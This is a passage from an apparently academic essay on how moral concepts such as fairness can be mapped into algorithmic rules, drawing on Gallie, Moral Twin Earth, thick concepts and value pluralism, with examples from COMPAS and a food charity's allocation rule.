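Many authors now use Gallie's phrase "essentially contested" for any heated argument. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has pointed out that "essentially" means the disagreement is about the core of the concept, not only its edges. People who disagree about whether fairness means rewarding merit or meeting need are arguing about the core, whereas whether a slight bruise counts as harm is a question about an edge, which people could settle by agreeing on a threshold.

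If fairness is essentially contested, two people can map it differently without either misunderstanding the word. Gallie thought no general principle could decide between their uses. He did not conclude that each use was correct, and his example of the champions does not show that any team's supporters are right.

### Six conceptions of justice

Gallie thought people used "social justice" in only two ways, one based on merit and the other on co-operation to give everyone a decent life. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, distinguish six conceptions of justice in Western thought and compare them by what people are owed, who is owed it and on what basis. They then imagine how each conception would shape a computer system that helps judges decide whom to detain, which is one use of COMPAS.

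| Conception | What justice requires | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Whatever distribution results from free exchange | Set a price for release and process the payment |
| Socialism | Goods according to need | Assess what detainees and their dependants need, such as work, a home or childcare |
| Fundamental rights | Equal basic rights and liberties for all | State the grounds for detention, keep records and hear challenges |
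| Utilitarianism | The greatest total wellbeing | Weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release |
| Communitarianism | Whatever fits a community's own values | Apply the community's standards, perhaps with its members taking part in decisions |
| Social justice | A voice for groups, especially marginalised ones, and provision for the needs they express | Let the affected groups decide what to measure and whether to use the system at all |

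Predicting crime is central only to the utilitarian design, and Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka think COMPAS comes closest to this conception. They place the best-known critics of COMPAS, who objected that its errors fell unevenly on racial groups, nearer to social justice. The measures that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over all assume that the court uses predictions. Other conceptions would lead designers to record different features, such as whether a defendant can pay or has a child at home.

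Although the designs differ widely, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka treat all six conceptions of justice as views about the same subject, which is what each person is due and can rightly demand of other people and of institutions. Even the capitalist design fits this account. It sounds outlandish, but they point out that the US bail system already lets some defendants pay for release before trial. Critics of bail call it unjust rather than unrelated to justice, which suggests that they and its defenders are using the word for the same thing.

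The exact number of conceptions, six, matters less, because someone else could reasonably divide the field differently. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka sort the conceptions partly by whether they distribute goods according to need or achievement, and to fit fundamental rights into this scheme they have to count being human as an achievement.

A group can also act on several conceptions at once. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka discuss community networks that buy and share food. In one network, a pizza-maker switched from organic to regular flour to save money. On the capitalist conception, this switch is how a market should work. A utilitarian would weigh the damage to the environment against the benefit to members who can't afford organic food. Some food hubs charge wealthier members more to subsidise poorer ones, which is closer to the socialist conception. The members had to settle these conflicts case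 by case, without saying which conception they were using.

Guidance for engineers can use a moral concept without specifying any interpretation of it. Under the Robots for Social Justice framework, engineers should distribute opportunities and resources equitably within communities, but the framework doesn't define what makes a distribution equitable. Two engineers could both follow it and build systems that favour different people.

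### Moral Twin Earth

Gallie relied on a shared exemplar to explain how people with different criteria can be arguing about the same thing. Other philosophers have looked instead at how words come to refer to things. According to the popular causal theory, a word refers to whatever regulates people's use of it in the right way.

Hilary Putnam supported this theory with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves much like H2O. The people there call it "water". Most readers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If an Earthling says that a glass contains water and a Twin Earthling says it doesn't, they could both be right.

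Some naturalist moral realists, who think that moral claims describe objective facts and that these are natural facts, apply the causal theory to moral words too. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a story about Moral Twin Earth. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. On Earth, let us imagine, people call an act "good" when it maximises overall happiness, and this property regulates their use of the word.
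2. On Moral Twin Earth, people call an act "good" when they can will it as a universal law, and that property regulates their use.
3. The word plays the same part in both places. People use it to decide what to do, and they resent those who act otherwise.
4. The causal theory implies that the two words refer to different properties, just as the two words "water" do.
5. But if an Earthling calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it is not good, the second seems to be denying exactly what the first asserted.
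6. So the causal theory is wrong about moral words, and any form of naturalism that depends on it fails.

Whether the disagreement seems real depends heavily on the third step. Elliott and Isserow imagine visitors who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss and muscle gain. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

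Horgan and Timmons later used the same kind of story against the view that a community's shared moral beliefs fix the meaning of its moral words. If they are right, the meaning of "fair" is not the pattern of features that leads a group to use the word. A company then couldn't defend its mapping by saying that it matches what its customers mean by "fair", because people who apply the word to different things could still contradict those customers.

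### What could make it one subject?

Some philosophers accept that the two communities disagree and try to explain how their words could refer to the same property. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appeal to reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. On this view, "wrong" can refer to such a property even if a community's use of the word fits it only roughly, because no similar property is as easy to refer to. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, also argues that the reference of "wrong" is stable, but derives this from a theory of how to interpret people, together with some moral assumptions.

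Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds. We revise our views about justice when we improve our moral theory, rather than deferring to a science as we defer to chemists about what water is. Two communities could therefore respond to very different natural properties and still be talking about the same moral kind.

On all of these views, two mappings of "fair" can be rival attempts to describe one property. If they give opposite verdicts on a case, at most one is right, and even a mapping that matches everybody's usage could be mistaken. But accepting this requires believing in a property of fairness that both sides refer to. For readers wary of that metaphysics, Dunaway and McPherson offer an alternative that explains why moral words seem to keep the same reference without accepting that they do.

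Väyrynen thinks the causal theory can be defended without such additions. In Richard Boyd's version, a word refers to moral goodness only if at least some of its users are reasonably good at finding out what is good, so that their beliefs tend to get closer to the truth. Väyrynen asks what would happen if the two communities kept reasoning, free from bias and bad luck.

If the communities converge, the theory implies that they were referring to the same property all along, and Horgan and Timmons have no objection. Boyd described past disputes over slavery and the divine right of kings in this way. If the communities never converge, at least one of them keeps missing truths about goodness. Väyrynen argues that they must then differ in the role the word plays, the accuracy of their starting beliefs or the reliability of their reasoning. Horgan and Timmons's argument depends on its being obvious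 that the communities mean the same thing by "good", and this is no longer obvious once we imagine such a difference.

On this view, whether people with rival mappings share a concept depends on where further reasoning would lead them. If the food charity's staff and the volunteer V6 would eventually agree about who should get the food, they are disagreeing about the same thing now. If they would never agree, it is unclear whether they share a concept. Researchers can't wait for such a discussion to end, but they can run a short version of it by giving both sides the same facts and asking again. Väyrynen also mentions that Boyd allowed for a case in which two communities end up with different and incommensurable ways of flourishing. "Good" might then refer partly to each, and two mappings could both be partly right.

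Elliott and Isserow question whether people need to mean the same thing to disagree. In one of their examples, Kano has told Sonya that a match will begin when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. She shakes her head and says the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, yet she is clearly disagreeing with him, because she thinks the wind will keep the clouds away.

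They treat Moral Twin Earth in a similar way. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, Kano says that it is not, and each claim is true in the speaker's own sense of the word. But Sonya also thinks that people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity. Kano denies this, so the two disagree about those reasons whatever each means by "obligatory". If this is right, whether ProPublica and Northpointe meant the same thing by "fair" may matter less than it seemed. Even if they didn't, they could still disagree about which errors should count most when a judge decides whether to keep someone in jail.

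### When both sides are right about their own word

In *Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2012) imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" guide action exactly as ours do but apply to different acts. The causal theory and several other popular theories of moral language allow for such a community, so they are false if it is impossible.

If such a community is possible, we could meet its members as they are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to do it. They agree that this is true in our sense of "ought", but reply that they ought* to do it, using Eklund's notation for their own sense of the word. They then kill the child, although neither side has said anything false.

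Eklund considers two responses. We might say there is a further question about which community is acting on the right notion, but we can only state it using our "ought", which settles it in our favour, or theirs, which settles it in theirs. Or we might say there is no further question, but then doing what we ought starts to seem less important. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) gives a practical version of the problem, in which a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know all the facts about what is good in both senses and still have to choose which sense to use in deciding what to do.

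A designer with accurate mappings of two different concepts of fairness faces a similar but less mysterious choice. Eklund's problem is about the most general words we use to decide what to do. "Fair" is narrower, so the designer can ask, without favouring either side's use of the word, which kind of fairness a court ought to aim for.

### Can features capture a moral concept?

If no list of recorded features could capture a moral concept, two people who share it might both fail to capture it. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly for thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. For example, "selfish" normally expresses criticism, but it applies only to someone who puts their own interests ahead of other people's to some degree. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they describe little about an act.

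A programmer would naturally want to split a thick concept in two, keep the description and leave out the evaluation. In 1981 John McDowell argued that this can't generally be done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs his argument from two premises:

1. If we could split a concept into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things, someone could learn what the concept applies to without understanding the evaluation.
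2. Nobody could learn what it applies to without understanding the evaluation.

It follows that we can't split the concept in this way.

To support the second premise, McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider to a community's moral outlook. For example, someone who can't imagine the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" might still learn that lewdness has to do with overt sexual display. But he would struggle to predict which dances, paintings and jokes the community would call lewd, because its members are responding to what they find shameful.

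A further thesis, called shapelessness, would explain his difficulty. It holds that the things a moral concept applies to share no real similarity that anyone could understand in non-evaluative terms. A beating, a joke and a silence can all be cruel, and according to this thesis, we will never find a neutral description that fits all cruel acts and no others.

Shapelessness is compatible with consistent moral verdicts. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that most philosophers who study the nature of morality think two acts can't differ evaluatively unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If two acts are alike in every non-evaluative respect, either both are cruel or neither is. Someone with unlimited time could therefore list every possible cruel act in neutral terms, but if shapelessness is true, the list would look like a jumble to anyone who didn't already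 understand cruelty.

Roberts also thinks that McDowell's point was about evaluation in general, so it would apply to thin concepts as well. She argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be split has to accept shapelessness, and with it two strong views about morality. One is holism, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The other is particularism, which denies that moral judgment depends on general principles. Holism would be a problem for the simplest mappings, such as the weighted sums that Kim and colleagues fitted to people's choices about self-driving cars, because those sums give each feature one fixed weight per person.

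### The separabilists' reply

Separabilists think that a thick concept has distinct evaluative and descriptive parts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that an outsider couldn't work out what the concept applies to, but they reject McDowell's first premise. They suggest that calling a distribution "distributively just" means roughly that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution that has them good. The evaluation and the description are separate here, but from the description alone we know only that the thing is a distribution. To know which distributions are just, we also need to know which properties make them good.

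Their analysis of "courageous" also includes an evaluation in the description. A courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. A program that records a man running into a burning building can't distinguish courage from recklessness without some way to judge whether he went in for something worth the risk, such as a child rather than a hat.

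So both sides agree that a designer can't get a mapping just from the meaning of the word and a neutral description of the case, but they disagree about what else is needed. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, it could be a conception of justice. One person thinks a distribution is good if it follows need, another if it follows waiting time, and both fully understand "distributively just". Once they name the properties, a program can check for them. But if shapelessness is true, even someone with a settled view of justice couldn't write a neutral list of properties that covers every case.

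Simon Blackburn adds a moral reason for separating the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept. He claims that men who call grown women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticise this, he thinks, we must be able to say what they are responding to without endorsing the response. An opponent can reply that a rough description is enough for criticism, even if it doesn't pick out exactly the people these men would call cute. The worry matters in practice because a system trained on such men's judgments could learn to apply their word correctly and reproduce an attitude that deserves criticism.

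### Learning from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that if shapelessness were true, nobody could learn a moral word. A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel. She then applies the word to new acts, and other speakers mostly agree with her. If the acts she learned from had nothing in common, this agreement would be luck. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the acts must share a pattern in their non-evaluative features, even if nobody can state it.

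A defender of shapelessness can answer that the child learns to see an evaluative similarity. She grows up among people who care about suffering and humiliation, comes to care about them too, and so learns to recognise cruelty. This explains why she agrees with people who share her concerns. But her senses supply only sights and sounds, which something in her brain turns into verdicts about what is cruel. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that this process follows a pattern. Their opponents can reply that whatever it follows is far too complicated to count as a similarity that anyone could understand without sharing those concerns. The dispute is partly about how simple or intelligible something must be before we call it a pattern.

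A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, looks like a good test. Suppose a developer trains one on 10,000 messages between colleagues that annotators have labelled as cruel or not, and it agrees with them on 95 percent of 1,000 new messages. If its inputs really are non-evaluative, this is evidence that non-evaluative features are enough to predict how these annotators apply "cruel" to messages of this kind. It also casts doubt on McDowell's second premise, since the program seems to have learned much of what an outsider supposedly could not learn.

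The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of message. Suppose a woman has had a miscarriage, and a colleague who knows this sends her a cheerful card on the date her baby was due. The words are kind, but the card is cruel because of what the sender knew. The developer could add a feature for the sender's knowledge. Someone who believes in shapelessness expects new exceptions to keep appearing however many features the developer adds, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith expect an underlying pattern that would cover them. We can't tell who is right from a high score on messages from the original source.

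The classifier's inputs may not be neutral either. Many classifiers now use a language model's internal representation of a text, and the model was trained on writing in which people praise and blame one another. It may already represent some messages as humiliating or spiteful. Such a classifier is less like McDowell's outsider than like someone who has read much of the insiders' writing, so its success is weaker evidence against shapelessness than the success of a program that only counts words.

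If a model failed to learn a moral concept, that would not prove the concept is shapeless. The developer may have had too few examples or left out an important feature, or the annotators may have disagreed.

Classifiers can't settle whether two groups share a concept either. Suppose two groups label the same court decisions as fair or unfair, and a developer trains one classifier on each group's labels. Each classifier predicts its own group's labels perfectly, and the two often disagree. The groups may still share one concept of fairness, since the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth also use "good" in two perfectly regular ways and still seem to contradict each other.

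## Which views in ethics allow more than one mapping to be right?

Suppose that the two pantries from the opening example are equally far from the charity, so travel time no longer matters. The first pantry had its last delivery eleven weeks ago and serves a neighbourhood with a 12 percent poverty rate. The second had its last delivery two weeks ago and serves a neighbourhood with a 50 percent poverty rate. Fairness requires the charity to send today's load to the first pantry under a waiting rule, but to the second under a need rule.

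Suppose also that supporters of the two rules share a concept of fairness and agree about every fact in the files. Gallie explained how they could still have a genuine dispute, but he did not say that both sides could be right. Whether both can be right depends on what kind of answer a moral question has, and philosophers disagree about that.

### One right answer

Dworkin thought that people give up on the right answer too easily. A dispatcher who has compared the pantries carefully and still can't decide may say that she is unsure. If she says instead that there is no right answer, she is making a bolder claim, because it means that no argument, even one she has never heard, could show that one pantry has the better case. Dworkin thought that this claim, like any other moral claim, needs moral reasons to support it.

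Dworkin's opponents can reply that being unsure is no evidence for a right answer either. Dworkin accepted this, so his argument shows that uncertainty alone doesn't establish pluralism about mappings, but it doesn't refute pluralism. Some philosophers reject even this limited conclusion. Tormin, for example, defends the sceptic against Dworkin in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*.

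Monists about value have a more direct reason to expect one answer. If pleasure is the only basic value, the charity should send the food wherever it will produce the most pleasure, and poverty rates and waiting times matter only as clues to where that is. If the pantries tied, the charity could choose either, and it would be false to say that it had to choose a particular one.

The monists' main argument is that rational choice needs a common measure. Blum (2023) explains in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* that two amounts of one value can be compared, at least in principle, but it is hard to see how one basic value could outweigh another without a further value to compare them by.

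Critics of monism argue that it has trouble explaining regret. Someone who rightly sends the food to the poorer pantry may still regret passing over the other one, which makes little sense if she just chose more of the same good. Thomas Hurka replied that a monist can regret what happens to particular people. If either one person can get five units of pleasure or another can get ten, the right choice leaves the first with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not moral regret, because on the hedonist's view pleasure matters morally but its distribution does not. The objection is especially awkward here because fairness is largely about who gets what.

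A monist can still use more than one mapping. Many monists distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do, since a person who constantly tries to calculate the best outcome may do worse than one who follows a simple rule. One charity might get the best results by helping whoever has waited longest, and another, with better data on its clients, by helping whoever has the greatest need. Both rules would then be acceptable as tools, though neither would be a correct account of fairness.

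### Being unsure which answer is right

Someone who believes in a single right answer can still take both rules seriously. Suppose the dispatcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that fairness depends on need and a 40 percent chance that it depends on waiting. If a mistake would be equally bad in either case, she should follow the need rule. But if she thinks that wrongly passing over the pantry that has waited longest would be twice as bad as wrongly passing over the poorer one, she should follow the waiting rule, even though she thinks it is probably mistaken. Sending the food to the poorer pantry would then have an expected badness of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for sending it to the other.

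The calculation depends on the judgment that one mistake is "twice as bad" as another, but this compares mistakes across two moral views, and neither view provides a way to do that. A defender can say that a rough comparison is better than ignoring every view except the most likely one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises another difficulty, which is that the dispatcher would still have to convince people who assign different probabilities to the views. Uncertainty therefore explains how both rules can be reasonable, though at most one of them is correct about this load.

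### Right for one community

Relativists go further and reject what Wong, in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, calls universalism, the view that there is a single true or most justified morality. They usually argue from disagreements that reasoning seems unable to resolve. If each side's view follows from its own moral code, and nothing shows that either code is better, perhaps moral claims are true only relative to a code. On this view, the waiting rule would be right for people whose code puts taking turns first, and the need rule for people whose code puts hardship first.

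The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* discusses the common objection that relativism makes the disagreement disappear. If one person says something is legal and someone in another country says it is illegal, both may be right without disagreeing. Yet the two groups at the charity do seem to disagree. A relativist can reply that people wrongly take their moral claims to be absolute, and that relativism is a proposal about what they should believe instead. The groups also still have a practical conflict, because there is only one load.

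Experiments on whether people think moral questions have a single right answer have given mixed results. Researchers typically describe two people who disagree and ask whether at most one of them can be right. Many participants say yes, but fewer do when the two come from very different cultures. Participants are also more likely to expect a single right answer about robbery than about abortion.

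Relativism fits a dispute between distant societies better than one inside a Pittsburgh charity. The charity's staff and volunteers live in the same area, and any of them may also belong to a church or profession with its own standards, so a relativist has to say which group's code counts.

Wong also limits which moralities can be true. He argues that morality has to make co-operation possible among people who are partly self-interested, so any plausible morality must include some form of reciprocity. Several moralities can meet these requirements, and they often share values but rank them differently. On a view like Wong's, a code that puts need first and one that puts taking turns first might both qualify.

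### Questions without a determinate answer

When two moral views conflict, an absolutist thinks that one must always be wrong, and a relativist denies this. Wolf (1992), in *Two levels of pluralism*, expects a pluralist to say that one must be wrong in some cases but not in others. She starts from the idea that morality contains several basic values with no complete ordering. When two of them conflict, there may be no principle that yields a unique answer. But many moral questions involve no such conflict, so they can have a single answer that holds everywhere. Wolf calls questions without a unique answer indeterminate rather than relative, because nothing settles them for anyone, whatever their culture.

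If the pantry question is indeterminate, it isn't true of either pantry that fairness requires the charity to choose it. Both rules are therefore wrong to select one, and a more accurate rule would return "no verdict" for this pair. Saying that the charity may therefore choose either pantry would be a further moral claim.

Not all pluralists accept this indeterminacy. *Moral Pluralism and Value Conflicts* finds it more plausible to be a pluralist about what is good and a monist about what is right. For example, relieving hardship and taking turns could both be good, while a single principle, priority for the worst-off, determined what the charity should do. Wolf's supporters can ask what justifies that principle. If it rests on a ranking of the two goods, the goods have an order after all; otherwise, it needs some other defence.

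### Values without a common scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* notes that Berlin, the political philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism, left parts of it ambiguous. His central idea was that basic values such as justice and mercy cannot all be fully realised together. If a judge must choose between giving a criminal the punishment he deserves and showing him mercy, something of value is lost either way. Berlin thought political movements built around one supreme value were bound to sacrifice the others.

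In his earlier work he also held that reason cannot settle conflicts between basic values. People can only choose according to their own preferences, which he thought was partly why they value freedom so highly. If need and waiting are values of this kind, neither pantry has the better claim and their claims are not equal either, so the charity has to pick one.

Blum objects that people reason about such conflicts all the time. Legislators weigh liberty against equality when they set economic policy, and their debates would be pointless if no position were better supported than another. Many pluralists answer that an experienced person can use practical wisdom, a kind of trained judgment, to identify the better option without a common scale. This answer doesn't make clear what the wise person is detecting, and a donor who wanted to know why one pantry received nothing would learn little from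 it.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives pluralists a clearer reply by separating two ideas. Values are incommensurable if no single unit measures them both. Options are incomparable if nobody can rank one as better than, worse than or equal to the other. Incommensurability does not imply incomparability, because one option can be better than another even if nobody can say by how many units.

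The lack of a common measure for values shows only that they have no exact weights. A content moderator can know that a credible death threat should come down, even though removing it limits free expression, without knowing exactly how much expression a given gain in safety is worth. This weakens an argument in *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026), which describes a content-moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Following Berlin, Spizzirri argues that these values have no correct weights because they have no common measure.

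### On a par

Chang also thinks that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual case for this possibility begins with what she calls the small improvement argument. Applied to the pantries, it goes like this:

1. Neither pantry is the fairer choice.
2. If the first pantry had waited twelve weeks instead of eleven, its claim would be slightly stronger.
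3. Even then, it would not be the fairer choice.
4. So the original claims were not equal, because any improvement to one of two equal claims would make it the stronger.

Someone who believes there is one right answer will reject the first premise and say that one pantry is fairer but we can't tell which. For readers who accept the premises, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses three explanations. The pantries may be incomparable, "fairer" may be too vague to rank them, or they may stand in a fourth relation besides fairer, less fair and equally fair, which Chang calls being on a par.

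To show that such options are comparable, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The same reasoning would apply to the pantries if we shortened the first one's wait one day at a time, until the poorer pantry clearly had the stronger claim.

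In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that Chang's reasoning resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if we keep removing grains, the heap eventually disappears. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and Elson argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the same vagueness in "comparable". Chang had anticipated the worry that vagueness explains these cases. She argues that a coin toss can settle whether to call a borderline bald man bald, but doesn't seem to settle which of two very different careers is better. Those who favour the vagueness explanation reply that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we don't need to introduce a new relation.

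Either explanation would support pluralism about mappings. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses two options as on a par if a person may rationally prefer either one. One designer could then prefer the pantry that has waited longer, another the poorer one, and neither would be mistaken. If vagueness is the explanation, neither preference is clearly mistaken. On both accounts, the designers should describe their choice as fair without claiming that it is the only fair one.

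### From many values to many mappings

Value pluralism alone does not show that fairness has several correct mappings, because fairness and liberty could be separate, conflicting values and still have exactly one correct mapping each. To show that fairness has several, a pluralist can argue that fairness itself contains considerations that do not reduce to one. Berlin thought that some values were divided in this way. Reason's *What's the Big Idea* (1996), a review of John Gray's book about Berlin, gives the example of equality, which can mean equal opportunity or equal welfare. Fairness might similarly include both need and time spent waiting.

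A value with several parts can still have one correct weighting, so having several parts does not by itself make more than one mapping acceptable. In an example from Chang that Blum discusses, a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who is slightly better at history. The first clearly has more philosophical talent, even though talent includes both qualities. Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* distinguishes weak pluralists, who hold that several properties can make things good, from strong pluralists, who hold that there are several kinds of goodness and usually think these have no common scale. If need and waiting are two properties that make a delivery fair, there could be an exact amount of waiting that counts as much as a given amount of need, and so one correct mapping.

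A simple formula shows what the pluralist has to add:

score = poverty rate in percent + k × weeks since the last delivery

The load goes to the pantry with the higher score, and k is the number of percentage points of poverty that count for as much as one week of waiting. If k is 3, the first pantry scores 45 and the poorer one 56, so the poorer one gets the load. If k is 5, they score 67 and 60, and the first pantry gets it. The scores are equal when k is about 4.2. Someone who thinks fairness sets k at exactly 4.5 believes that fairness has several parts but only one correct mapping. A pluralist about mappings has to say that fairness doesn't fully determine k, so that any value from, say, 2 to 6 would be acceptable.

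Even then, both original rules are incorrect as general mappings. The need rule, which sets k at zero, would rank a pantry with a poverty rate of 51 percent and a delivery yesterday above one with a rate of 50 percent that has waited half a year. The waiting rule, which ignores poverty, would rank a pantry with a rate of 5 percent that has waited eleven weeks above one with a rate of 80 percent that has waited ten. No value of k from 2 to 6 gives either result. Each rule selects an acceptable pantry in the original case, but the mappings that could both be right are more moderate, such as those with k at 3 and k at 5.

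Martha Nussbaum's work suggests another way to connect the two kinds of pluralism. She thinks there is one objectively correct understanding of the human good, but that a virtue such as justice may sometimes have more than one correct conception, depending partly on a community's practices. On this view, k could rightly be 3 in one town and 5 in another without any moral truth being relative. But once a town's practices had settled the matter, the view would not make both values right there.

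### Reasonable without being correct

Rawls explained reasonable disagreement without assuming that more than one side is right. He listed causes of disagreement that affect even careful and sincere people, and called them the burdens of judgement. At the charity, the evidence about who is going hungry may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Concepts such as need are vague and have hard cases. People's experience also shapes how they weigh values, so a volunteer who once relied on a food pantry may judge differently from one who has managed a warehouse. Different kinds of moral considerations often support each side, which makes an overall judgement difficult. No institution can realise every value, so people have to decide which to put first.

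All these burdens are compatible with a single right answer. They explain how someone can reach the wrong answer without being careless, stupid or selfish. A person who accepts them can therefore call an opponent's mapping reasonable and still think it wrong.

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, uses Rawls's view to argue that the main task in aligning AI with human values is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory. Human rights are one candidate, because people support them for different religious and philosophical reasons. Another approach is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Even if a company had found the true moral theory, evidence and reasoning would probably not persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful systems would impose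 it on people who reasonably reject it.

People can agree on a principle and still map it differently. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness". He points out that people who accept this principle may disagree about whether it applies only to a system's procedures or also to who gains and loses.

One might also object that any fair way of choosing principles already assumes a conception of fairness, which is a problem when fairness is the concept in dispute. This doesn't always rule out such a procedure, because people who disagree about which pantry should get the food may still accept a vote as a fair way to decide, as V6 did at the charity.

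### Should we keep every measure that has supporters?

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep conflicting measures of fairness, partly because each one preserves part of the concept. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that games resemble one another without sharing a single defining feature. For example, chess and football both have rules, and chess and tag both have winners. If fairness is like this, any one measure captures only part of it, as an IQ test captures only part of what we mean by intelligence, and dropping a measure loses information.

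The argument depends on whether we treat the measures as requirements or as considerations. Dai and Xiao call a set of measures inconsistent if no model can satisfy them all, apart from trivial cases. If fairness required every measure in such a set, no model could be fair outside those trivial cases. If each measure is only one consideration among several, a model can do well on some and badly on others without contradiction. The comparison with games supports only treating the measures as considerations, since an activity doesn't need every feature of every game to count as a game.

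Even on that reading, each measure needs a separate argument that it captures part of fairness, because conflicting with the other measures doesn't show that it does. Hat size would often disagree with an IQ test, but leaving it out would not make our picture of intelligence less complete. If Hedden is right that fairness does not include equal error rates, dropping that measure loses no information about fairness either. Dai and Xiao concede that inconsistency does not logically imply plurality, but reply that people's values do conflict, so any attempt to make the measures consistent will leave some views out.

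Their other main argument is that each measure represents how some person or group understands fairness. They cite psychological research suggesting that people in individualist cultures tend to favour equity, while those in collectivist cultures put more emphasis on equality and need, especially within their own group. If developers remove a measure, the people who understand fairness that way are no longer represented.

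Support alone doesn't justify keeping a measure, however. Suppose some volunteers want to serve their own church's pantries first, and sincerely call this fair. The charity has a reason to listen to them, especially if it plans to impose a different rule on them. But their support doesn't show that church membership is part of fairness. People may also accept a measure because they haven't understood it, as the research on public comprehension of fairness measures suggested. Dai and Xiao want tolerances that stop any one objective from overriding the "legitimate claims" of the others, but someone has to decide which claims are legitimate, and can't do so by counting supporters.

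They also make the practical argument that training a model on conflicting objectives can stop it from exploiting the quirks of a single measure. In one of their examples, adding a privacy constraint to a medical-imaging model lowered its performance on internal test data by 2 percent but raised it at an outside hospital by 5 percent. This is a good reason to try several objectives. But the example involves privacy and accuracy, so it doesn't show that rival measures of fairness improve one another. A measure could also be useful in this way without capturing any part of fairness.

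### Does anything go?

A pluralist can accept two mappings of fairness and still call some choices unfair. Critics worry that accepting two leaves no grounds for objecting to a third, and Yumatle notes in *Pluralism* that people often confuse pluralism with relativism and that some thinkers treat them as closely related. But a third pantry, for example, might be in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 10 percent and have had a delivery last week. It would be less needy than either of the others and would have waited less time, so it would score lowest for every positive value of k. If the dispatcher sent the food there without some other reason, she couldn't defend the choice by saying that reasonable people disagree about the other two.

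The limits of 2 and 6 for k are vague, but 75 is still clearly too high, because poverty would then hardly matter. A critic may ask who decided on those limits, and argue that if 6 is acceptable, 6.1 surely is too, and so on up to 75. This is the puzzle of the heap again. A vague boundary does not make the clear cases unclear, just as some people are clearly bald even though no precise hair count defines baldness.

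The limits still need a justification, and it can't be that most people accept them. Wong bases his limits on what people need to live and work together. Philippa Foot also thought that some moral disagreements have no rational resolution. But she held that common features of human nature limit what a good life can be, and that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was objectively wrong. Pluralists about fairness need similar reasons, which would count against a mapping even in a society where everyone supported it.

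## What makes a mapping unacceptable?

Suppose the food charity adopts a need rule and a volunteer objects to it. She could say that fairness isn't about need, and then she and the charity disagree about conceptions. But she could also accept need as the aim and argue that this rule pursues it badly. She might point to any of these faults:

- The rule gets a clear case wrong. It favours a pantry whose clients are comfortably off over one that has waited just as long and whose clients are skipping meals.
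- It measures something else. One neighbourhood's recorded poverty rate is high because thousands of students live there, and most of them eat in college dining halls.
- It applies its own conception inconsistently. It takes account of need at large pantries but ignores it at small ones.
- It rests on a false factual assumption. The rule assumes that clients live near their pantry, but most of one pantry's clients come by bus from elsewhere.
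- Someone chose it for its result. The director tried ten formulas and kept the one that favoured a friend's pantry.

None of these objections depends on whether fairness is about need or waiting. But an objection that appeals to a clear case is only as strong as people's agreement about that case, and whole societies have agreed on unjust verdicts. Evidence about what a rule measures and how someone chose it depends less on moral agreement.

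### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

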